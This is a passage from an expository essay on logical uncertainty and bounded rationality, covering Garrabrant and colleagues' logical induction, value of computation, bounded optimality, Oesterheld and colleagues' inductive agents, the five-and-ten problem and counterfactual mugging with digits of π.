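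A trader can also profit by buying shares of a theorem while the market still underprices it. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and the program emits this theorem on day 20. A trader buys one share a day. By day 19 it has spent $9.50, and its shares are still worthless in some open world. From day 20 onwards each share is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader gains 50 cents per share while the price stays at 50 cents. It has never risked more than $9.50, so it exploits the market.

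A single mistake does not violate the criterion. A reasoner that sells one ticket on the true digit of π too cheaply is exploitable only if an efficient trader can keep finding similar bets. Logical inductors also avoid Elga and Rayo's chain argument this way, since the criterion does not require the credences on any particular day to respect any particular entailment.

### Why prices that no trader can beat exist

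It is not obvious that anything satisfies this criterion, because traders choose their trades after seeing the prices. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is 30 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy, but if the price is 60 cents, it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying one share to selling one share at 50 cents would trade at every price.

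Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring strategies to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the number of shares bought or sold. If a continuous strategy buys at 30 cents and sells at 60, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

Their algorithm has a part called MarketMaker, which sets prices against a single trader whose strategy for the day it can read. Let p be a list of prices for all the sentences the trader might trade that day, and let T(p) be the list of how many shares of each it would buy at those prices, with sales counted as negative. MarketMaker considers the rule

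new price = p + T(p), cut off at $0 and $1.

The rule raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. Because the rule is continuous and keeps every price between $0 and $1, Brouwer's fixed point theorem implies that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade in a given sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0. None of these trades can make money, since a share is always worth between $0 and $1.

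A program cannot always find such prices exactly, so MarketMaker searches until it finds prices at which the trader gains no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, which adds up to one dollar.

A logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders, which the algorithm's TradingFirm routine combines into one. Each trader is a program paired with a polynomial time limit, and TradingFirm lists all such pairs. If a program has not produced a valid strategy within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Trader k joins the firm on day k, so the firm has only finitely many members at any time. Another routine gives each trader a budget of b dollars, for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than that. The firm makes 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times the trades of trader k with budget b.

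The budgets limit the firm's losses. If every member lost its whole budget, the firm would lose $2, the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and could lose at most $2 through the others, so it would exploit the market too. But MarketMaker sets the prices against the firm, which therefore gains less than a dollar. So no efficient trader exploits the market, and the prices are a logical inductor.

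The algorithm does not need to interpret the sentences. It could receive them as numbered items and learn only that certain ones, such as sentences 92,305 and 19,666, are true. The traders do not need a complete view of mathematics either. One might only compare the price of each sentence with that of its double negation, buying the cheaper and selling the more expensive. Hypotheses in ordinary Bayesian statistics, by contrast, must each assign a probability to every observation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way the algorithm updates its credences is not very transparent. The reason for any given price is spread over an enormous number of trades.

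### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to meet only two of the 17 requirements, that they be computable and that nobody can exploit them in practice. They then proved that these two imply ten others. In most of the proofs, they show that if the prices failed to reflect some pattern, an efficient trader could make money from the failure forever, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

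The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, making at least 20 cents per cycle, and the trader's profit would grow without bound. The limiting prices are coherent. Every theorem's price converges to $1 and every refutable sentence's to $0. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" equals the sum of their limiting prices, because a trader could make a riskless profit from any lasting difference.

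Some sentences are independent of the axioms, which neither prove nor refute them. The prices of these sentences never settle on $0 or $1. Suppose the price of an independent sentence fell towards $0. A trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. It would keep collecting shares without ever spending more than its dollar. A world in which the sentence is true would always remain possible, and in that world the trader's wealth would grow without limit.

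This also shows an effect of giving up Gaifman's requirement. For any particular search through the proofs of Peano arithmetic, a logical inductor comes to expect that it will not find a contradiction. But if the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that no search will ever find one, so a logical inductor working from them never becomes certain of this, however many searches have found nothing.

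#### Theorems that are quick to state and slow to prove

Demski's prior was already coherent in the limit. Logical induction's distinctive results concern the credences it assigns before any proof arrives. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems such that a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 as n grows, a result they call provability induction. If the sentences are all refutable instead, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 0.

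The program that generates the sentences only has to write them quickly, and proving them may take far longer. Suppose a second, slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program on that input proves it. For n = 1,000, that run might not finish until day 10¹⁰⁰. Yet for all large enough n, the logical inductor gives the nth sentence a price close to $1 by day n.

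To prove the theorem, suppose that the price of φₙ on day n falls below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader buys one share of φₙ when this happens, then waits until the deductive program has output φₙ before buying again. It never has more than one share awaiting proof, so its risk stays below a dollar, and it gains at least 5 cents each time.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it. The comparison is apt, but it suggests a stronger guarantee than the theorem provides. Hardy was judging a particular formula, whereas the theorem applies only in the long run and does not specify how many formulas have to turn out right first.

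The same kind of argument applies to relations between sentences. If the slow program outputs exactly one of 0, 1 and 2 on each input, the day-n prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" for input n approach a total of $1 as n grows, even if the logical inductor cannot identify the correct output. If exactly three out of every seven sentences in some list are true, the seven prices approach a total of $3, and the total stays close to $3 even as individual prices change with other evidence.

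Provability induction also gives results about the halting problem. If an efficient procedure generates a sequence of programs that all stop, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability near 1 to each of them stopping, without running them. If the programs run for ever but the axioms cannot prove this, the probability it assigns to each one running for ever stays below 1, even in the limit. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns to "the nth program stops within f(n) steps" tends to 0.

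#### Calibration and statistical patterns

Suppose a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 80% to infinitely many of the sentences in an efficiently computable sequence. If the proportion of these that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. A forecaster can achieve this kind of calibration without forecasting well. If its 80% predictions come true too rarely, it can compensate by assigning 80% to some statements that are certain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result. If an efficient rule, which may itself use the inductor's probabilities, selects sentences whose proportion of truths converges, the average probability assigned to those sentences converges to the same proportion. So no efficient rule can find a group of such sentences whose probabilities stay too high or too low on average.

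The condition that the proportion settles down matters. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group is tied to a different remote digit of π, and its sentences are all true if the digit is even and all false if it is odd. Someone who cannot work out these digits should give every sentence a credence of 1/2. But each new group contains about nine times as many sentences as all the earlier groups together. If the latest group is true, about 90% or more of the sentences so far are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated even though its credences were sensible. Observed frequencies are a poor test of a reasoner whose mistakes tend to be correlated. The prices still tend to 50 cents under a more careful definition of randomness, which counts sentences only after there has been time to find out about earlier ones.

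A sequence without such clusters is called pseudorandom with frequency p if a proportion p of its sentences are true, both overall and in every infinite part of the sequence that an efficient rule using the market prices could select. If the sequence is also efficiently computable, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p, because otherwise a trader could again profit. For example, if the price kept falling to p − 0.05, a trader could buy each time and gain about 5 cents per share on average, since a proportion p of its shares would pay out in the long run.

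### Which digits of π cost ten cents

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this result with the sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7". They write that if late digits are difficult to predict, a logical inductor gives this sentence a probability of about 10% for large n. The example conflicts with provability induction if n counts both the digits and the days, which is the natural reading. The sentence about the millionth digit would then have a probability of about 10% on day 1,000,000.

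Known methods compute the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so on day n a program can write down whichever of "the nth digit is a 7" and "the nth digit is not a 7" is true. These sentences form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the price a logical inductor gives the nth sentence on day n must approach $1 as n grows. If the market kept the price of "the nth digit is a 7" at 10 cents, a trader that computed the digits could gain 90 cents by buying whenever the digit was a 7 and 10 cents by selling whenever it was not.

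That has led to the complaint that the criterion is too strict. The digits show no pattern that helps predict the next one, so a sensible bounded reasoner would presumably assign 10% to each possible value of a digit until it had a reason to compute that digit. A logical inductor cannot stay at 10%, because some trader in the market is computing all the digits.

The complaint is correct about ordinary digits, but the 10% result depends on the digits being difficult to predict. In the detailed version of their example, Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit of π in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual two-place form, Ack(3, 3) is 61, while Ack(4, 4) is so large that even the number of its digits is too long to write out. A program can easily write the sentence "the digit in position Ack(n, n) is a 7" on day n, but it has no known way to check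 it in the time available. If 7s make up a tenth of these digits and no efficient rule can predict where they fall, the price on day n tends to 10 cents.

The example is this extreme because traders can use the market prices, which the logical inductor may have spent much longer computing than any trader could spend on its own calculations. The prices might therefore reveal a digit that the traders couldn't compute themselves. The sequence has to look random even to a trader with access to those prices.

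The price of 10 cents is also temporary. "The digit in position Ack(5, 5) is a 7" is either provable or refutable, so its price eventually goes to $1 or $0. The theorem is about its price around day 5 as one member of a sequence, and it guarantees nothing about any single member. Similarly, a credence of 1/10 for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit would be in the spirit of the theory, but no theorem requires a logical inductor to have it on any given day.

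The complaint still has some force against this definition of "efficient". A trader whose time limit is n¹⁰⁰ qualifies, though on day 10 it may take 10¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any real computer could perform. However, the framework does not depend on polynomial time, which Garrabrant and colleagues chose mainly for mathematical convenience. If traders were limited to, say, a number of steps proportional to n, the same construction would produce a logical inductor that runs faster and detects fewer patterns. One could also admit only traders whose programs are short. But then some of the theorems would no longer hold, and one would have to decide which patterns a reasoner may reasonably miss.

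### How little the theorems promise on any given day

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. One could set every price to zero on day 23, including that of "1 + 1 = 2", and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion. It would also do so if the prices were nonsense for the first billion days. The criterion therefore gives a user no guarantee about the answer on any particular day.

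No computable bound on how fast prices improve can cover every theorem, though such a bound would be useful. Suppose a computable function f gave, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of the sentence. The second looks for a margin ε and a day after the one given by f on which the price is still no higher than 1 − ε. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. But Church and Turing showed that no program can decide which sentences are theorems for theories of this kind, so f cannot be computable. Useful bounds might still exist for special classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how speed of learning trades off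 against running time.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. MarketMaker tries one list of prices after another. Even if prices were limited to whole cents, ten sentences would allow about 10²⁰ lists, and MarketMaker has to check each list it tries against every way the sentences could be true or false. TradingFirm also simulates more traders every day. Garrabrant and colleagues do not recommend using the algorithm, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis about a stream of data, weighted by simplicity. Solomonoff's method is not computable, but practical methods that combine the forecasts of many simple models resemble it and often work well.

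The claim that logical inductors outpace deduction is based on a comparison in days, which does not account for running time. If a theorem's proof would arrive on day 1,000 and the logical inductor gives the theorem an accurate probability on day 10, the inductor is 990 days ahead. But computing the probabilities for day 10 may take more steps than finding the proof directly. The advantage in computing time is clear only for sequences whose proofs lengthen faster than the logical inductor slows down. This is certainly true of the Ackermann digits, but not of most questions that people want answered.

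Garrabrant and colleagues suggest an experiment that would avoid much of this computation. It would cover a narrow subject, include a modest number of very fast traders, and use standard approximation methods to find prices at which they nearly stop trading. It is an empirical question whether such a system would learn to respect logical relations well enough to be useful. The theorems would not apply to it directly, because their proofs rely on every efficient trader eventually taking part.

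The framework can extend beyond mathematics. The sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image, with the camera replacing the program that emits theorems. If some sentences were about pixels and others about numbers, a single market would handle both empirical and logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this extension but do not develop it.

*Logical Induction* also makes only a cautious claim about Garber's problem of old evidence. A logical inductor gets better at recognising patterns in what it has already seen, so in a weak sense old facts can support new ideas. But a trader that joins the market on day 1,000 can't profit from explaining theorems that were already priced at $1 on day 500. It can gain influence only from later trades, as if Einstein's theory had received no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit and had to wait for new observations. The algorithm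 also doesn't explain how anyone thinks of a good theory, since it runs through every possible program.

Questions about what would follow if something impossible were true cause a related difficulty. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves lacking a property called modularity. Before a proof arrives, a logical inductor must assign some probability to the theorem being false, and its probabilities for what would follow may well be reasonable. But no theorem guarantees that they are, and once the probability of "Fermat's Last Theorem is false" has fallen to zero, ordinary conditional probability given that statement is undefined.

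Finally, a logical inductor cannot direct its computation toward a particular question. It works through its list of traders in a fixed order regardless of the stakes, so someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot make it focus on sentences that bear on that conjecture. It might give Savage's bettor the credence of 1/10 that makes the digit worth computing, but it has no procedure for deciding whether to compute the digit or for directing its computation to it. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate decision-making program could consult a partly trained logical inductor and sometimes decide to train it further, though they describe the idea as purely speculative.

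## Choosing between options one cannot fully work out

Savage suspected that expected utility theory could not account for the resources that thinking uses without paradox. In a draft that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he admitted that he could not demonstrate this. A single calculation that uses a known amount of resources causes no paradox, but a problem arises when the agent must also work out whether the calculation is worth doing.

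### What a calculation is worth

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a choice between an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1, and one that pays 0.6. As in Savage's bet, standard decision theory permits only the option that in fact pays more, and nobody can work out which one that is. Yet it seems clear that someone who cannot predict the digit should take the 0.6.

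Suppose instead that the digit is near enough for a computer to find, but the calculation uses resources that the agent values. An agent that gives each value a credence of 0.5 can get 0.6 without computing anything. If it computes the digit first, half the time it gets 1 and the other half it takes the 0.6, for an average of 0.8. The calculation therefore adds 0.2 on average, and the agent should skip it if the resources are worth more than that.

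Now let p be the agent's credence that the digit is 1. If p is below 0.6, the agent would otherwise take the sure 0.6, so computing gains it 0.4 whenever the digit is 1. If p is above 0.6, it would otherwise bet on the digit, so computing saves it 0.6 whenever the digit is 0. Hence

value of computing = 0.4p if p ≤ 0.6, and 0.6(1 − p) if p ≥ 0.6.

The value is highest, at 0.24, when the two options look equally good. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, which is always the case for a logically omniscient agent.

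An unreliable calculation can be worth doing, but only if its result could change the choice. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if a certain binary digit is 1, and its credence that the digit is 1 is 0.5. A method of calculating the digit that is right 90% of the time raises the agent's expected payoff by 0.15. A method that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because even when its answer is "1", the bet's expected payoff is only 0.6, the same as the sure option.

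### Deciding how long to deliberate

To reason like this, the agent needs to know how much effort a calculation takes and how reliable it is, and finding that out also takes thought. The agent then has to decide whether the extra thought is worthwhile, which raises the same problem again.

I. J. Good noted in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to follow. In 1971 he proposed that agents maximise expected utility while taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating, which he called type II rationality. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian apply this idea to a chess program with a time limit for each move. A type II rational program would examine whichever positions led it to the best move it could find within the limit. But working out which positions to examine may take far more computation than the limit allows. Good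 suggested a fairly simple way of choosing them, which Russell and Subramanian consider nearly practical but far from optimal. It is hard to see what would justify using it in a program that is supposed to deliberate optimally.

Herbert Simon's alternative was to set a standard in advance and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. This ends deliberation, but setting the standard well is another optimisation problem.

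In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) tried to show that the regress is harmless. He imagines an agent who gets $100 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the agent gets nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can choose right away or first try to test the number on a computer. If unsure how to test it, the agent can buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language. Every added option brings its own uncertainty, and with it further options for reducing that uncertainty.

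Lipman asks whether the list can ever be complete, meaning that it contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about everything on it. Extending it once for each whole number is generally not enough, because a procedure that uses one calculation from the first extension, one from the second, and so on for ever belongs to no single extension. Lipman proves that the list does become complete if one continues past all the finite stages, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one calculation can draw on. The agent can then choose whatever looks best on the complete list without having to think through the infinite sequence, which serves only to show economists that a consistent model exists.

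So the regress does not make the idea of a bounded agent contradictory. But Lipman takes the agent's impressions of its options as given, however mistaken, and the proof does not show how to construct the list. An agent who thinks it best to spend a lifetime reading about algorithms fits the model as well as one who tests the number. The model may be adequate for describing how people behave, but it does not show how an agent should choose.

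### Judging the program instead of the choice

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking which program a machine should run, whereas Good had asked which deliberation was best for each decision. V(l, M, **E**) is the average score that program l earns when it runs on machine M in a set of possible environments **E**, weighted by their probabilities. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest V of all the programs that M can run.

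For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. A program that searches every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but score badly, because it would run out of time. At least one of the other programs has the best expected score under tournament rules, which makes it bounded-optimal. Any time it spends deciding what to think about comes off the same clock, so its score already accounts for that time.

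In simple settings, Russell and Subramanian can find the best program. One of their models is a machine that reads addresses on letters and must sort each letter into a bin before the next one arrives. It has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the machine should use the five-second procedure. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds, the seven-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected quality is 0.21. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one gives 0.25, because the machine usually has at least a rough answer when the letter arrives.

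Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they have not found the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who is bounded too. The designer also has to supply the scores and the probabilities of the environments. Even so, bounded optimality seems a better standard than type II rationality, because some program always meets it, and a designer who cannot find the best program can still run two candidates and see which does better.

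### Learning which recommendations to follow

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard that a program can meet without anyone having to find the best program. Their agent makes an endless series of choices, each from a finite set of options. After each choice, it sees only the reward, between 0 and 1, for the option it took. The theory does not assume that there is a fact about what reward the other options would have given.

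In each round, the agent also states an estimate of the reward it will get. It considers a set of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within a certain time limit. Each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a number, called its promise, which is the reward it predicts for that option. Write eₜ for the agent's estimate in round t, hₜ for the promise of some hypothesis and rₜ for the reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions:

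- It does not overestimate. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds tends to zero or less as T grows.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the sum of rₜ − hₜ over those tests must fall without limit.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, because no hypothesis can promise more than 1. To satisfy both, the agent has to estimate as much as the reliable hypotheses promise and then earn that much.

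#### The digits of π again

Suppose that in round t one option gives a reward equal to the binary digit of π in position 2ᵗ, and the other gives a known reward xₜ. The position doubles each round, so the agent soon cannot compute the digit within the time limit. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that half of these digits are 1s and that nothing with the agent's computing power can predict them better than chance.

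One hypothesis always recommends the option with the known reward xₜ and predicts exactly that reward. Its prediction is correct in every test, so the sum of rₜ − hₜ, the actual reward minus the predicted one, stays at zero. The agent may therefore estimate less than xₜ in only finitely many rounds.

Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. In tests the digit yields 0.5 on average, so the sum rises by about 0.01 per test. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5.

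In the long run, then, the agent's estimate is at least the larger of xₜ and 1/2. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward has to be that high too. If it cannot predict the digits, it can achieve this only by taking the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and the known amount when xₜ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the known amount is always 0.6, the agent learns to take it without needing a credence about the digit.

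#### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance in each round, such as 1/(n × i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis on the list. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, but the total allowance paid out in a round shrinks towards zero.

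Winners can overpay only by spending their allowances, so the average overestimation also shrinks to zero. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the winning bid without winning, it must be short of money. Its allowances add up without limit, so it can stay short of money only by losing an unlimited amount in tests, which is what the second condition requires.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do. If it could run within the same time limit, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would not satisfy the second condition.

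#### Guarantees and limits

If every decision includes an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, and an efficient hypothesis can identify that option, the agent's average reward is eventually at least as high as the average of those minimums. So a swindler cannot keep taking money from an agent that can safely refuse. If an option's payoffs are random, or the agent cannot distinguish them from random, the agent also learns to earn at least their average, provided an efficient hypothesis can compute it.

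Oesterheld and colleagues also give what they call a folk theorem for two such agents playing a game against each other repeatedly. Each agent eventually earns at least its maximin payoff, the most it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move, whatever the other plays. For any pattern of joint moves that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two such agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern.

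In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Two agents can learn to cooperate nearly all the time because mutual cooperation gives each more than the maximin payoff of 1/3, even though either would get more by defecting in any given round. They can keep cooperating despite a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 1. The agents that Oesterheld and colleagues construct test this hypothesis in rounds when the other player is also defecting, so it earns only 1/3 each time and builds a record of falling short of its prediction.

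This is encouraging for anyone hoping for cooperation, but it also shows that the criterion is weak, because it requires enough tests without requiring them to be typical. In the π example, the agent could not time its tests to coincide with zeros because it could not predict them. Here, the unfavourable timing of the tests keeps cooperation stable. The theorem also allows two agents to defect nearly all the time, so it cannot be used to predict what any particular pair will do.

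All these guarantees are about long-run averages, so, like the logical induction criterion, they don't cover any particular round. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the odds at which people should bet on Goldbach's conjecture, or how best to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. Their agent is also myopic. It learns to maximise the reward from the present choice and ignores how that choice affects later ones. Suppose testing a certain hypothesis once would reduce the reward from every later option to zero. An agent that ran the test would still satisfy their criterion, because it would learn to estimate rewards of zero from then on. This is a serious limitation if some mistakes are irreversible.

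### Omniscience that contradicts itself

So far the objection to logical omniscience has been that it takes more computation than any real agent can do, but in some decisions it is impossible even with unlimited computing power. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a₀ gives a reward of 1/2. Option a₁ gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

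Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, knows its own program and always takes the best option. Its choice follows from its program, so it knows what it will choose. If it will choose a₀, then a₁ is worth 1, so a₁ is better. If it will choose a₁, then a₁ is worth 0, so a₀ is better. Both cases contradict the assumption that the agent always takes the best option, so no such agent exists.

A boundedly rational inductive agent facing this offer repeatedly learns to take a₀ almost every time. One hypothesis recommends a₀ and always correctly promises a reward of 1/2, so the agent has to earn 1/2 on average. It can't do that if it often takes a₁, which yields nothing whenever the agent takes it. The criterion depends only on the rewards the agent receives, so the agent can ignore what a₁ would have yielded.

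Many theories of learning evaluate an agent by its regret, the difference between the reward it earned and the reward it would have earned from the best alternative. By this standard, the agent does badly on the adversarial offer, since it misses out on 1/2 in every round. An agent can achieve low regret by choosing at random in a way the environment cannot predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think that rationality requires low regret. In one of their examples, minimising regret also minimises reward. An agent takes the first of two options with probability p. The first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more. If the agent always takes the first option, it earns 3/4 and its regret is 1/4, whereas if it never does, it has no regret but earns only 1/4.

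The adversarial offer is artificial, but games between agents that can predict each other have the same structure. Each player's best move depends on what the other expects, and each may have a reason to do something the other didn't predict.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can go wrong by reasoning about its own program even when nobody is trying to outwit it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the rules of its small world, in which it receives whichever bill it takes.

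The agent spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect it never to find a proof that the smaller bill is worth more.

The proof involves the statement P: "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

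1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and it is false that the agent takes the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, because it knows its own program.
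5. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system of this kind can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P.
6. So P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That statement is true only because the agent does not take the $10. Everything the agent has proved is correct, so further thought would not help.

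To compare its options properly, the agent has to work out what would happen if it took the $10. But its program and the rules of its world determine what it does, so if it takes the $5, "the agent takes the $10" is logically false, like a wrong statement about a digit of π. The agent needs a logical counterfactual, an account of what would be the case if something logically false were true. Most theories of counterfactuals do not provide one, because they rely on other possible worlds, and there is no possible world in which this program does something different with the same input.

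Using probabilities does not avoid the problem. The expected utility of taking the $10 depends on probabilities conditional on the agent taking it, which are undefined if the agent is certain that it will not. Giving up logical omniscience makes this certainty less likely but does not rule it out. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an agent cannot simply maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's credences, because the same difficulty arises with options it does not take.

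One might leave the agent slightly unsure what it will do, perhaps because a hardware fault could interfere. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this makes the probabilities well defined but not sensible. They imagine an agent that always goes left. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would probably do harmful things as well. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly and keeps going left, although it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

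Another remedy is to make the agent try every option occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. If it meets similar problems often enough, it will find out that the $10 bill is worth $10. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns this too, because following the hypothesis that recommends the $10 always yields the promised reward. But neither remedy helps with a choice that comes up only once. Occasional experiments can also mislead. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. One unpredictable theft might go unnoticed or be excused as an oddity, so the applicant could conclude from the experiment that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer would see a settled habit of stealing in the program and reject the applicant.

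People easily choose the $10 over the $5. Someone who tries to imagine taking the $5 might think "I'd have to be blind", but still sees that it would be the worse choice. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something that nobody yet knows how to formalise. That seems right. But people don't have to prove theorems about their own brains to choose between two bills, so their example may not tell us much about how an agent that does have to prove theorems about itself should reason.

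### A coin toss decided by π

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov proposed a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs the agent $100 and gains it nothing.

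Keeping a secret can require paying for the sake of something that did not happen. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant treat as equivalent, Alice gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it brings p to 0, so she loses nothing. But if Bob can predict that she shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 each time and she loses only 25 cents. To follow this better policy, she has to hide a low card and lose 25 cents, even though she would lose nothing by showing it.

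Wei Dai's updateless decision theory recommends following the policy that the agent's earlier self would have committed to. On this theory, Alice hides the card and the agent pays the $100. The question becomes harder if a digit of π replaces the coin flip. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the millionth digit is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 had it been even. The agent doesn't know the digit when it settles on a policy, but computes it before deciding whether to pay.

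*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a speculative post on a variant that Dai had suggested, argues for paying. Someone who now gives even and odd a credence of 1/2 each would probably want to program the agent to pay later, even when faced with a proof that the digit is even. By those credences, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it does with the coin. If the agent would refuse after doing the calculation, a reliable predictor will know this and pay it nothing if the digit is odd.

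The argument against paying is that an even digit, unlike a coin that landed tails, could not have turned out otherwise. If the digit is even, no agent with a policy of paying collects the $10,000 in any possible world. The agent's earlier credence of 1/2 was reasonable, but it reflected a calculation the agent had not yet done. Now that the agent has done it, on this view, it has no reason to give up $100 for the sake of a possibility that it has proved never existed.

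Defenders of paying can reply that the way the predictor picks the digit matters. If it picks a position at random, the agent's uncertainty about which digit it will face is ordinary empirical uncertainty, and the problem is the same as with the coin. This resembles Good's device of the assistant who knows which digit a bet is on. But the reply does not settle the case in which everybody knows from the start that the bet is on the millionth digit.

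A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raises a different objection, that the problem may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out whether the agent would have paid had it checked the digit and found it even. But an agent that checks an odd digit finds that it is odd. The predictor could imagine the check going wrong, but then it would be predicting how the agent behaves when its reasoning is faulty. The difficulty disappears if the agent does not check, because the predictor then only has to consider what the agent would do if told that the digit was even.

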